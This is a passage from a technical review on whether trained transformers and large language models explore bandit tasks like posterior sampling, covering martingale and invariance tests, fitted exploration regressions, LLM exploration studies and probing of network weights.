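The average stays at 2/3 whichever arm comes next, because rewards that the agent made up contain no information about the real task. In a real task, the rewards are informative, so the probabilities should drift towards the best arm.

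### The networks and the tests

Chen and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' five-armed Gaussian bandits, five-armed bandits with 0/1 rewards and uniformly drawn success rates, and ten-armed linear bandits with two features per arm. Their transformers were the same size as Lee and colleagues' four-layer bandit network, and they trained them on 80,000 tasks, or 800,000 for linear bandits.

An ordinary DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot generate its own rewards and the martingale test does not apply to it. The researchers therefore made two variants with an added reward output. DPT' learns to predict the optimal arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories recorded from Thompson samplers. This makes GDPT closer to Algorithm Distillation than to DPT, and an ideal GDPT would copy the sampler that produced its data.

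For each invariance test, they generated a history in each of 5,000 new tasks, altered it without changing any arm's count or total, and recorded how much each arm's probability changed. They altered the histories in two ways:

- *Sorting* puts the pulls in ascending order of reward.
- *Reward replacement* keeps the pulls in place and gives each one a new reward, $r'_t=\hat\mu_{a_t}+u_t-\bar u_{a_t}$. Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward, $u_t$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $\bar u_a$ is the average of those numbers over the arm's pulls. They did not use this method for 0/1 rewards, since the new rewards would no longer be 0 or 1.

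The null hypothesis is that the average change is zero for every arm. Random shuffling cannot test this when the original pulls were independent, because the shuffled histories would have the same distribution as the originals. The average change would then be zero even for a network that was sensitive to order.

The researchers tested all arms together with a paired Hotelling test. Because the changes across arms sum to zero, they dropped one arm. With $\bar Z$ the vector of average changes for the others, $S$ their covariance matrix and $N=5{,}000$, the statistic is

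$$T^2=N\,\bar Z^\top S^{-1}\bar Z.$$

Under the null hypothesis, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of arms.

For the martingale tests, they fixed a starting history of 25 to 400 pulls, generated 5,000 continuations of 50 to 450 pulls from the network's own predictions, and applied the same test to the change in probabilities.

### Nearly every test rejects

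At the 5% level, the numbers of rejections were as follows.

| Network | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | not applicable |
| DPT' | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions come from bandits with 0/1 rewards, where GDPT had collected the starting history itself. One started from 50 pulls and continued for 100 (p = 0.099), and the other started from 100 pulls and continued for 400 (p = 0.094). Several other results in this setting were close to the threshold. Correcting for the 15 tests in this setting would lower the threshold to 0.05/15. Only eight tests would then reject, and none of the five that started from 50 pulls would.

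The failures occurred despite good performance. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT closely matched Thompson sampling in both regret and results on fixed records, and DPT' also came close on fixed records. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance comparable to Thompson sampling does not by itself imply posterior sampling.

They then checked whether sensitivity to order explained the failures. In new versions of DPT and DPT', they removed the positional encodings, let every token attend to every other token and averaged the final representations. At inference, they also put the tokens into a standard order. Sorting then made no difference to the output, but all 24 replacement tests in Gaussian bandits and all 30 martingale tests of DPT' still rejected.

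There was no reason to expect these changes to fix the replacement test, because a network that ignores order can still apply a nonlinear function to each reward before averaging. The rewards 0 and 1 have the same total as 0.5 and 0.5, but their squares add up to 1 instead of 0.5. To depend only on totals, the network has to learn to treat rewards linearly or cancel out the differences. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) describes other ways to reduce order sensitivity, including training on shuffled data and changing which tokens can attend to which, but these would leave the same problem.

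### The p-values do not measure the size of the deviation

Some p-values are below $10^{-300}$, which is strong evidence that the average change is not exactly zero. However, with 5,000 histories, even a tiny change can produce p-values this small.

The Hotelling statistic shows roughly how large the change is. The square root of $T^2/N$ is the average change in standard deviations, for the weighted combination of arms that makes this value largest. With five arms, the test rejects when the value exceeds about 0.044. For sorted Gaussian histories of 50 pulls from fixed records, DPT's p-value was $2.88\times10^{-112}$, which corresponds to 0.32 standard deviations. DPT's largest p-value in any invariance test, $2.31\times10^{-4}$ in linear bandits, corresponds to about 0.08.

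Neither value can be converted into a change in action probability, because the paper does not give the standard deviations. A shift of 0.32 standard deviations would change the probability by about 0.0003 if the standard deviation were 0.001, and by about 0.03 if it were 0.1. A network with the smaller standard deviation would be a posterior sampler for most practical purposes.

The same calculation complicates comparisons between architectures. When rewards were replaced in fixed records of 50 pulls, the order-invariant design reduced DPT's shift from 0.46 to 0.18 standard deviations but raised that of DPT' from 0.13 to 0.47. The standard deviations may also have changed, so it is unclear which design deviated more in probability.

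The altered histories are also unlike those in training. Lee and colleagues' method for collecting Gaussian data makes every order of the pulls equally likely, so 50 pulls would occur in ascending order of reward about three times in $10^{65}$ records. Reward replacement produces rewards with a standard deviation close to 0.58 around each arm's average, compared with 0.3 in training. In training, a reward should fall more than 0.9 from the arm's true mean once in 370 pulls, but after replacement one reward in ten is about that far from the arm's average. The training loss barely constrains the output for such histories. An exact posterior sampler would still handle them correctly, so the failures are evidence against the claim that the network is one. They are weaker evidence about how the network behaves on ordinary histories.

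Replacement also assumes that the network treats the noise level as known. A Bayesian agent that was uncertain about the noise could reasonably react to more scattered rewards, because its sufficient statistics would include the sum of squared rewards. This agent would fail the test even though it was a posterior sampler. It would not be the ideal DPT for these tasks, however, because their noise was always 0.3.

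### A network could be sensitive to order and pass

The invariance tests can also miss large deviations. In the Gaussian and 0/1 bandits, the task prior, the data-collection methods and the two alterations all treat the five arms alike. If the network does too, so that swapping two arm labels in the history swaps their output probabilities, the average change must be the same for every arm. Since the changes add up to zero across the arms, each average is exactly zero, even if individual changes are large.

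Such a network would satisfy the null hypothesis however strongly its action probabilities depended on the order of the history. It could rely mostly on the last few rewards, so that sorting almost any history would change the probabilities greatly, but across many tasks the increases and decreases for each arm would cancel.

The rejections therefore mean that sorting and replacement changed the probabilities in a way that favoured particular arm labels. An exact posterior sampler's probabilities would not change at all, so this is still a violation. It is also consistent with Petrov and colleagues' finding that a transformer trained by reinforcement learning was biased towards particular arms. But $T^2$ measures only the part of the change that favours particular labels, and the total change could be much larger. The average total variation distance between the outputs for the original and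 altered histories would measure the total change directly, because distances cannot cancel.

The argument does not apply to the linear bandits, where each arm has its own fixed features, or to the martingale tests, which each start from a single history in which the arms have different records. But a test from a single starting history cannot measure how common a failure is.

### Ideal versions of DPT' and GDPT could drift too

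The martingale property holds when the imagined rewards follow the agent's actual predictions for the arm it pulls. But DPT' is trained to predict the optimal arm's reward, so it generates each imagined reward as if the pulled arm were the best one.

The earlier example shows the effect. After one success of A, the expected success rate of the better arm is 3/4, whichever arm that is. A perfectly trained DPT' would imagine pulling A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and in both cases it would predict a success with probability 3/4. If it imagines pulling A, the average probability of A becomes

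$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{16},$$

and if it imagines pulling B,

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac{7}{12}.$$

After one imagined pull, the overall average is 47/72, or 0.653, instead of 2/3. The network has drifted even though its action probabilities are exactly those of Thompson sampling. The tests used at least 50 imagined pulls, and the ideal model would also fail them, so the 80 rejections for DPT' are weak evidence against posterior sampling.

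GDPT avoids this problem, since its label is the reward that followed the recorded action. But it may have a smaller problem in Gaussian bandits, where its training histories came from what Chen and colleagues call Gaussian Thompson sampling. If this sampler had a Gaussian prior, an ideal GDPT would choose actions according to that prior while predicting rewards according to the uniform prior behind the tasks. This mismatch would cause some drift. With 0/1 rewards, a Thompson sampler with a uniform prior would match the tasks exactly, and GDPT came closest to passing in this setting. Even there, it failed every test that started from 200 or more pulls, with very small p-values.

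It is also unclear from the description whether the reward output depends on which arm the network has just drawn. If it doesn't, an imagined pull of a bad arm could come with a reward typical of a good one, which would make the probabilities drift.

### Direct comparisons with Thompson sampling

The total variation distances have a more direct meaning than the p-values, but Chen and colleagues show them only in plots. In the text, they say that the distance from Thompson sampling on fixed records in Gaussian bandits remains positive for both variants, which shows only that the distributions are not identical. They also note a gap in regret and total variation distance between DPT and Thompson sampling.

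Part of the distance may come from the comparison sampler, whose prior the paper does not state. The set-up follows Lee and colleagues, so the sampler may use their Gaussian approximation to the uniform task prior, and an ideal DPT would not match that exactly.

The mismatch is probably small. Suppose one of five arms is known to have a mean of 0.95 and the other four are untried. With the uniform prior, the probability that at least one of the four is better is $1-0.95^4$, or 0.19. With the Gaussian prior it is 0.22. The total variation distance from the ideal DPT would then be about 0.03, so a much larger distance would need another explanation.

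*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) compared a trained transformer with an algorithm that samples from the posterior over the possible tasks. In multi-armed bandits the transformer did better, and the posterior sampler chose worse arms in the early steps. If the transformer had sampled actions from the same posterior, the two would have done equally well on average. But always taking the most probable action could produce such a difference even if the transformer's probabilities were right.

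*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compared recurrent networks directly with Bayes-optimal agents by giving both the same inputs and measuring how far their outputs differed. The outputs were nearly indistinguishable. The optimal agent in the bandit tasks was the Gittins rule, so the result supports that rule rather than Thompson sampling. The DPT tests did not measure the distance between the model's behavior and one fully specified rule.

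### The failures count against UCB and greedy choice too

It would be a mistake to conclude from the invariance tests that the networks follow UCB instead. UCB1 uses only each arm's count and total, apart from an initial round in which it tries every arm once. Greedy choice, ε-greedy and the Gittins rule for these bandits likewise need nothing else from the history, and LinUCB uses the same sufficient statistics as posterior sampling does in linear bandits. A network that exactly followed any of these rules would not react to sorting or to replaced rewards. The tests therefore count against all of them as exact descriptions, while each could still be a good approximation. (A UCB rule whose bonus depends on the variance of the rewards could react to replacement, but not to sorting.)

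The martingale test distinguishes these rules better. UCB1 fails it because UCB1 can choose an arm with probability 1 and drop it after a failure, so the arm's average probability falls below 1. A network that passed the invariance tests but failed a properly designed martingale test would look more like UCB1 than Thompson sampling. None of the networks Chen and colleagues trained showed this combination.

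### Similar tests of language models

The martingale test came from research on language models. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) asked whether such models make Bayesian predictions from examples in a prompt. Their tasks involved no actions or rewards. In the simplest, the prompt described independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias and listed the results so far, and the model continued the list.

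If the model's predictions are Bayesian, the average result should be the same early and late in its continuations. Falck and colleagues generated 200 continuations per setting, subtracted the second-half average from the first-half average, and checked whether the difference fell within a 95% range computed from an explicit Bayesian model. They also tested how successive results were correlated.

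With 50 observed tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With continuations of 100, models left the range more often. When the researchers tested open models with continuations ten times as long as the observed data, the results kept drifting towards 1. In a task with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed at the setting the researchers highlight. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71, although a Bayesian model with a known noise variance of 1 would predict a variance above 1.

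The test's sensitivity may explain part of the difference between short and long continuations. By a rough calculation for a fair coin, 200 continuations of 25 tosses give a range of about ±0.03, so the test would usually miss a smaller drift. With 100 tosses per continuation, the range narrows to about ±0.014. Falck and colleagues also point out that small failures accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step goes wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations.

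Unlike Chen and colleagues, they worked out how much deviation would be acceptable. The posterior variance of the coin's bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ tosses, so deviations should be much smaller than that for the model's uncertainty to have a consistent meaning. Their plots mark a band of width $0.1/n$, which is 0.002 at 50 tosses. They also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses with uniformly distributed biases, which is more like DPT's training. The fine-tuned model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some tests.

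*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025), a direct reply, accepts that order sensitivity rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that it matters only as much as it worsens the predictions, measured by log loss. If $b$ is the Bayesian prediction and $q$ the model's, the expected extra loss at each step is $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$. The paper splits the average of this extra loss over different orders of the same data into the part that would remain if one averaged the model's predictions over those orders and the part that comes from using a single order.

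For 0/1 data, the language model Qwen2.5-7B had an extra loss of 0.020 bits per prediction after 256 examples. The researchers mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution, weighted at 1%, to avoid probabilities near zero. The loss is small, but the probabilities were still off by 0.04 on average. In a separate test of the same model family, the predicted probability varied with the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

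Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to predict 0/1 sequences, using four types of positional encoding and a fifth setup with none. In the network without positional encoding, whose output pooled all tokens, the order of the tokens had no effect beyond rounding error. In the other four, predictions varied across orders with a standard deviation between 0.0001 and 0.001. The average extra loss was around 0.002 bits per prediction for all five networks, and the worst order they sampled added less than 0.01 bits.

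These small transformers are the closest available guide to the size of order effects in a network like DPT. A change of 0.001 or less would be harmless for most purposes, but with 5,000 histories it could still produce p-values like those Chen and colleagues reported. The comparison is limited because predicting the next reward is easier than computing the probability that an arm is best, and errors in the two tasks may not be alike.

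DPT could make larger errors with little increase in its training loss. On the record with 10 pulls of A and 2 of B, Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 0.615. A network that chose A with probability 0.575 would have an expected loss of 0.670 on that record, compared with 0.666 if it matched Thompson sampling exactly.

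## Exploration models fitted to the choices of language models

Chen and colleagues could test DPT's action probabilities because they had trained the networks themselves. Many commercial language models return only an answer, and psychologists can observe only people's choices. In both cases, researchers have to infer the exploration rule from the recorded choices and rewards.

General language models also lack the training objective that gives AD and DPT their reference algorithms. Training on a large body of text doesn't determine whether a model should explore like UCB or like Thompson sampling, so researchers have to choose the candidate algorithms themselves.

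### Scoring a rule by its likelihood

A candidate rule gives each recorded action a probability, based on the history before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the record, and its logarithm is

$$\ell(\psi)=\sum_t\log\pi_\psi(a_t\mid D_{t-1}),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the rule's free parameters, such as a temperature. Fitting means finding the parameters that make $\ell$ as high as possible.

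After 6 successes in 10 pulls of arm A and 1 in 2 of arm B, Thompson sampling gives A a probability of 0.62, and softmax UCB1 with $\tau=1$ gives it 0.32. If the agent then pulls A, the odds in favor of Thompson sampling over softmax UCB1 rise by a factor of 1.9, and if it pulls B, they fall by a factor of 1.8. If the agent is a Thompson sampler, about sixteen such choices would raise the odds from even to 20 to 1 on average. Ordinary UCB1 gives A a probability of 0, so a single pull of A would rule it out even if it had predicted every other choice. Researchers therefore usually add some noise to a deterministic rule before comparing it with others.

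A rule with more free parameters can fit the same choices better just because it is more flexible, so rules should be compared on choices that were not used to fit them. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, a study of people, fitted four algorithms to two thirds of the participants and computed the likelihood of the remaining third's choices. A novelty-seeking algorithm predicted most people best. Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling explores by seeking novelty as such, but a study that compared only those two would still have found that one of them fit better.

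The last step is a recovery check. The researchers simulate agents whose rule they know, run the same analysis on the simulated choices, and see whether it identifies the right rule.

### Gershman's regression

Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, showed that two families of exploration algorithms differ in how uncertainty affects their choices. His regression for two-armed bandits starts from what an ideal Bayesian learner would believe about each arm. Suppose the arms' means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, and each reward has noise with variance 10. After $n$ pulls of an arm with total reward $R$, the learner's uncertainty and estimate for that arm are

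$$\sigma^2=\left(\frac1{100}+\frac n{10}\right)^{-1},\qquad Q=\frac{\sigma^2R}{10}.$$

Three quantities summarise the two arms:

- the value difference $V=Q_1-Q_2$
- the relative uncertainty $\mathrm{RU}=\sigma_1-\sigma_2$
- the total uncertainty $\mathrm{TU}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$

In Thompson sampling, the difference between the values drawn for the two arms is normal with mean $V$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{TU}$, so the probability of choosing arm 1 is $\Phi(V/\mathrm{TU})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For a UCB rule with a bonus of $\theta\sigma$ and independent noise of standard deviation $e$ in each arm's score, the probability is $\Phi\big((V+\theta\,\mathrm{RU})/(\sqrt2\,e)\big)$, as *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* derives. The regression combines the two:

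$$P(a=1)=\Phi\left(w_1V+w_2\,\mathrm{RU}+w_3\frac{V}{\mathrm{TU}}\right).$$

Exact Thompson sampling has weights $(0,0,1)$. Noisy UCB has positive $w_1$ and $w_2$, with $w_3 = 0$. If only $w_1$ is nonzero, the agent is greedy with constant noise.

For example, suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 10, arm 2 gives 4, and arm 1 then gives 6 and 5. The estimates for arms 1 and 2 are 6.77 and 3.64, with standard deviations of 1.80 and 3.02, so $V=3.14$, $\mathrm{RU}=-1.22$ and $\mathrm{TU}=3.51$. The table gives the probability of choosing arm 1 under three rules, with $\theta=3$ and $e=2$. In the last column, each arm has been pulled ten times and $V$ is unchanged.

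| Rule | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | After 3 and 1 pulls | After 10 pulls each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with noise | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| UCB with noise | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Thompson sampling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

When both arms have been pulled equally often, this UCB rule can't be distinguished from noisy greedy choice, and after the first history Thompson sampling is also close to noisy greedy choice. Telling all three apart requires a range of histories. Ordinary bandit play gives a poor range because the agent mostly pulls the arm that looks better, so that arm also becomes the less uncertain one.

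Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* by labelling each arm as safe, with the same reward every time, or risky, with variable rewards. Pairing a safe arm with a risky one changes relative uncertainty, so a UCB rule favours the risky arm even when the values are equal. Two risky arms have more total uncertainty than two safe ones, which makes Thompson sampling's choices less sensitive to the value difference. When the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of weights in this task, the correlation between the fitted and true weights was above 0.99.

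The 31 people in the experiment had positive weights on all three terms (0.166, 0.175 and 0.005). Even the smallest weight matters, because the terms have very different scales. After one pull of each of two safe arms, the assumed total uncertainty is about 0.0045, so a value difference of 10 makes $V/\mathrm{TU}$ larger than 2,000. The sizes of weights from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

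Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras ran a similar experiment with 116 people in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*. They compared versions of the regression by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The full regression scored 12,689, value and relative uncertainty together 12,874, and value alone 13,493. The Thompson term alone came last, at 17,262, so a mixture of the two strategies fit people's choices much better than pure Thompson sampling.

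### Language models in the two-armed task

*Can large language models explore in-context?* was an early study of exploration in general language models. It put the description of a bandit and the full interaction history in the prompt and let the model choose an arm. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, that study relied on summary statistics and had no human data. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted Gershman's regression and related models to the choices of language models, people and simulated algorithms.

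They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their fitted weights may not describe current models. Each model played 300 ten-round games in every condition, making 3,000 choices per condition. The human data came from 45 people who each played 20 games. The arms had the same prior and noise as in the worked example. For the basic models, the researchers compared a prompt that asked for only an answer with one that invited the model to write out its reasoning. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they varied the amount of built-in reasoning.

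The weights below are group averages. The last column is the average log-likelihood per held-out choice, which is −0.693 for 50/50 guessing and 0 for perfect prediction.

| Agent | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.162 | −0.028 | −0.181 | −0.382 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.195 | 0.033 | −0.169 | −0.337 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.135 | −0.042 | 0.046 | −0.338 |
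| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 0.016 | 0.146 | 0.720 | −0.311 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.355 | −0.007 | −0.711 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.638 | −0.314 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.003 | 0.383 | 1.860 | −0.178 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.006 | 0.660 | 1.952 | −0.168 |
| People | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.877 | −0.329 |
| Simulated UCB | 0.071 | 0.408 | 1.056 | −0.111 |
| Simulated Thompson sampling | 0.064 | −0.321 | 0.178 | −0.224 |

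Without reasoning, the language models mostly look like noisy greedy agents. For GPT-4o-mini, an exploration model with only the estimated values scored −0.385, and adding uncertainty never improved that by more than 0.004. For DeepSeek-R1, the same simple model scored −0.360, while the regression, which includes uncertainty, scored −0.168. Including uncertainty therefore raises the typical probability assigned to R1's choice from 0.70 to 0.85.

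Zhang and colleagues also fitted a softmax model,

$$P(a=k)\propto\exp\left(\beta\left[Q_k+b\,\sigma_k+\rho\,\mathbf 1(k=a_{t-1})\right]\right),$$

in which $\beta$ controls the noise, $b$ is the uncertainty bonus and $\rho$ measures the tendency to repeat the last choice. Reasoning raised both $\beta$ and $b$ in every model where they could vary it. The bonus went from −0.22 to 2.55 in DeepSeek-V3, from −0.11 to 1.67 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 1.20 to 2.56 in o3-mini, compared with 1.08 in people. GPT-4o-mini gained little, ending at 0.11. Changing the sampling temperature of the basic models made no systematic difference to their fitted parameters.

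More directed exploration did not always reduce regret. Over ten rounds, reasoning increased regret in three of the five models, for example from 10.9 to 16.6 in DeepSeek-V3. Ten rounds leave little time to benefit from exploration. In a 300-round version of the game, models with advanced reasoning came close to UCB's regret.

The prompt told each model that it was "a real human agent", which weakens the comparison with people because the weights may partly reflect how a model imitates a person. Two of the other published estimates are also puzzling. The stated prior for the group average of $w_1$ does not allow negative values, but the estimate is −0.106 for o3-mini with low reasoning and −0.363 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with high reasoning.

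### The regression does not recover the simulated algorithms

The bottom two rows of the table cast doubt on using $w_3$ to identify Thompson sampling. In theory, $w_3$ should be 1 for Thompson sampling and 0 for UCB, but the estimates are 0.178 for the simulated Thompson sampler and 1.056 for the simulated UCB rule.

Zhang and colleagues ran a successful recovery check on the softmax model in a different task. They simulated 100 agents that followed the model with known parameters, and all the true group values fell within the 90% intervals of their estimates. Like Tomov and colleagues' check, this shows that the fitting works when the agent follows the fitted model, but the simulated algorithms do not follow it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the coefficients as the closest description the model can give.

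The reversal in $w_3$ has plausible explanations. UCB switches arms when the value difference falls below the difference between the bonuses. These bonuses shrink along with total uncertainty, so $V/\mathrm{TU}$ predicts UCB's choices well. The simulated Thompson sampler estimates each arm's noise from the rewards, and its prior acts like one earlier reward of zero. Its uncertainty therefore differs from the $\mathrm{TU}$ in the regression, which assumes a known noise level and a much weaker prior.

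The fitted weights can be far off, as the worked example shows. The simulated UCB rule can reach that history and always pulls arm 2 when it does, but the weights fitted to its own choices give arm 1 a probability of 0.75. The weights fitted to the Thompson sampler give almost the same probability, 0.77, although the two algorithms work quite differently.

Even so, the data are strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1's choices do not follow exact Thompson sampling. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 10 on the first pull and arm 2 is untried. Thompson sampling with the correct prior chooses arm 1 again with probability 0.81. Under the weights fitted to R1's choices, that probability is 0.002, so R1 almost always tries arm 2.

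This does not show that R1 follows UCB, because a rule that tries each arm once and then sticks with the better one does the same. The comparison with the simulated algorithms does not resolve this, because their programs pull each arm once before the main rule starts. The fit seems to have excluded those forced pulls, since the Thompson sampler's weights would have given many of them a tiny probability, making its held-out score far worse than −0.224. So, unlike the language models' weights, the algorithms' weights probably do not reflect the choice of whether to try the second arm.

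### Rewards that drift

Zhang and colleagues' other task had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. Each language-model condition had 15 games, or 4,500 choices. The fitted uncertainty bonus $b$ was 0.88 in people but negative in all eleven language-model conditions, ranging from −2.5 to −10.5. For DeepSeek-R1, $b$ was 3.61 in the two-armed task and −2.46 in this one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language models failed to explore effectively in this task.

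The negative bonus is doubtful evidence for this, because the simulated UCB rule also had a negative fitted $b$ (−9.98) despite its explicit bonus. The regression's ideal learner accounts for drift in the arms' averages, so its uncertainty about an arm grows every round the agent doesn't choose it. UCB assumes fixed averages, and its bonus for an unchosen arm barely grows. It therefore keeps avoiding arms that are uncertain under the ideal learner.

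A language model could get a negative $b$ in the same way. The prompt mentioned uncertain rewards over time but did not say that the averages would drift. If a model assumed fixed averages, the regression measured its response to uncertainty that did not follow from that assumption. The high regret of the basic models is more direct evidence of a problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 3,686 points on average without reasoning. With reasoning, it lost 1,504, about the same as people's 1,509, but its bonus was still negative.

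The description of a language model's exploration also depends on which exploration model the researchers fit. Zhang and colleagues fitted another one that divides the random part of each arm's score by $(k+1)^\alpha$ after $k$ pulls. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 is optimal, and higher values mean the agent explores too little. By this measure, o3-mini explored too little, although in the two-armed task the softmax model had given it a larger uncertainty bonus than it gave people.

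### Separating what a model samples from what it concludes

In a bandit task, a bad choice can come from poor exploration or from misreading the evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a task in which sampling earns nothing. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the one it thinks is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in each round, which helps distinguish a choice based on the evidence from a habit of pressing the same button.

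The researchers collected 4,600 games from 46 people and at least 1,400 from each of 36 language-model conditions. The best strategy, always sampling the available button most likely to be biased, succeeds in 67.8% of games. People and the best language models both succeeded in about 61%.

Extended reasoning improved the models' conclusions much more than their sampling. In the eight models tested with and without it, extended reasoning reduced the loss from bad final answers by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from bad sampling by 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from the samples, but every language model sampled worse than people. Researchers who measured only total reward in a bandit task might have attributed the whole improvement to better exploration.

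Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a choice model to 1,400 games per condition, which contain 13,300 choices. Let $p_k$ be the posterior probability that button $k$ is the biased one. With perfect memory and no preference for particular buttons, the model's probability of naming $k$ at the end is

$$\pi_k=\frac{p_k^{\,\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\kappa}}.$$

At $\kappa=1$ this is Thompson sampling, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches always naming the most probable button. For instance, after a single red from button A, A's posterior probability is 0.375, and the model names A with probability 0.375 at $\kappa=1$ and 0.52 at $\kappa=2$. During sampling, the exponent rises as evidence accumulates. A separate memory parameter can make older evidence fade or early evidence dominate. In either case, the order of the samples matters and the agent is not a Thompson sampler at any $\kappa$.

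Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 sampled almost independently of the evidence, and the posterior probability of the button it sampled stayed near the chance level of 25%. With extended reasoning, that figure rose to 61% in the longest games, and the posterior probability of its final answer rose from 52% to 80%. Guiomar and colleagues also simulated games from the fitted models and found that the simulations reproduced the agents' behaviour. This is a useful check of the models on the tested histories, but it doesn't show that the same parameters would predict choices in a task where each sample also earns a reward.

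### Fine-tuning on an algorithm's records

Nie and colleagues (2024, cited by Zhang and colleagues) trained language models to explore by fine-tuning them on records from optimal bandit algorithms. If the records come from UCB and the training target is the next action, the objective is the same as in Algorithm Distillation, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce UCB.

Gershman's regression would be a poor test of whether such training had worked, because it mispredicts UCB's own choices. When the source algorithm is known, a researcher can run UCB on each history the language model produced and allow a small error rate $\epsilon$. With two arms, the likelihood of $m$ matching choices out of $n$ is $(1-\epsilon)^m\epsilon^{\,n-m}$. If the model matched UCB in 95% of 3,000 held-out choices, the mean log-likelihood at $\epsilon=0.05$ would be −0.199 per choice. The 150 mismatches would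 matter more than this average. If most of them followed the same kind of history, the model would have learned a different rule for those histories.

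## Evidence from inside trained networks

Fitted choice models, regret curves and tests of action probabilities describe an agent's behavior, but not how it chooses its actions. Researchers who have a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) can look for the mechanism directly. The main studies deal mostly with how a network estimates values or uses recorded experience, and much less with how it explores.

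### Probing, intervention and comparison of weights

A probe tests whether the activations contain a quantity, such as the number of times the agent has pulled arm A. The researcher collects activation vectors $z$ from many histories, fits a linear formula $w^\top z+b$ to predict the quantity, and checks the formula on new histories. If the predictions are accurate, the quantity is decodable.

A probe can decode a quantity from a network's activations even if that quantity doesn't affect the action. Activations carry a lot of information about the input that later layers ignore, and a probe may pick up something that is merely correlated with its target. This problem is especially serious in bandits. With a uniform prior, an arm with $s$ successes in $n$ pulls has the posterior Beta($s+1$, $n-s+1$). Both parameters are linear in $s$ and $n$, so if a linear probe can recover $s$ and $n$, it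 can also recover the posterior. A probe could therefore decode Thompson sampling's posterior from a network that follows UCB1 exactly.

Intervention tests whether the network uses the quantity the probe found. The researcher changes the activations partway through the forward pass and observes the output. Suppose a network has processed a record of 6 successes in 10 pulls of arm A and 1 in 2 of arm B, and the researcher edits its activations so that the probe reads 10 successes in 20 pulls for B. The edit leaves B's average at 0.5 but makes that estimate much less uncertain. A network that computes UCB1 from these quantities would switch from pulling B with probability 1 to pulling A with probability 1. Under Thompson sampling, the probability of pulling A would rise only from 0.62 to 0.69. If the output didn't change, either the network doesn't use what the probe found or it holds another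 copy that the edit missed. Edits can also mislead by producing activations that never occur naturally.

For small networks, researchers can compare the trained weights with weights set by hand to implement a known algorithm. They first have to allow for differences that don't affect the output, such as rescaled matrices.

### Temporal-difference learning in trained weights

The closest match of this kind involves temporal-difference (TD) learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained transformers without a softmax in their attention to estimate a state's value from a record of states and rewards.

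In their hand-built version, each token starts with the features $\phi_j$ of one state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. Each layer then overwrites the reward entry with the current TD error,

$$\delta_j=R_{j+1}+\gamma w^\top\phi_{j+1}-w^\top\phi_j,$$

and the next layer uses these errors to improve the estimate. No token stores the weight vector $w$ itself. Suppose there is one state, which always pays 1, and $\gamma=0.5$, so that the true value is 2. With a step size of 1, three layers give estimates of 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

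Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem, and repeated the training with 30 random seeds. The training loss measured how good the value estimates were, not how the forward pass produced them. After rescaling, the average learned weights closely matched the hand-built ones. The same architecture can also compute a rival method, residual gradient, but training did not produce it. TD learning did not emerge when every training task had the same transition probabilities or the same features.

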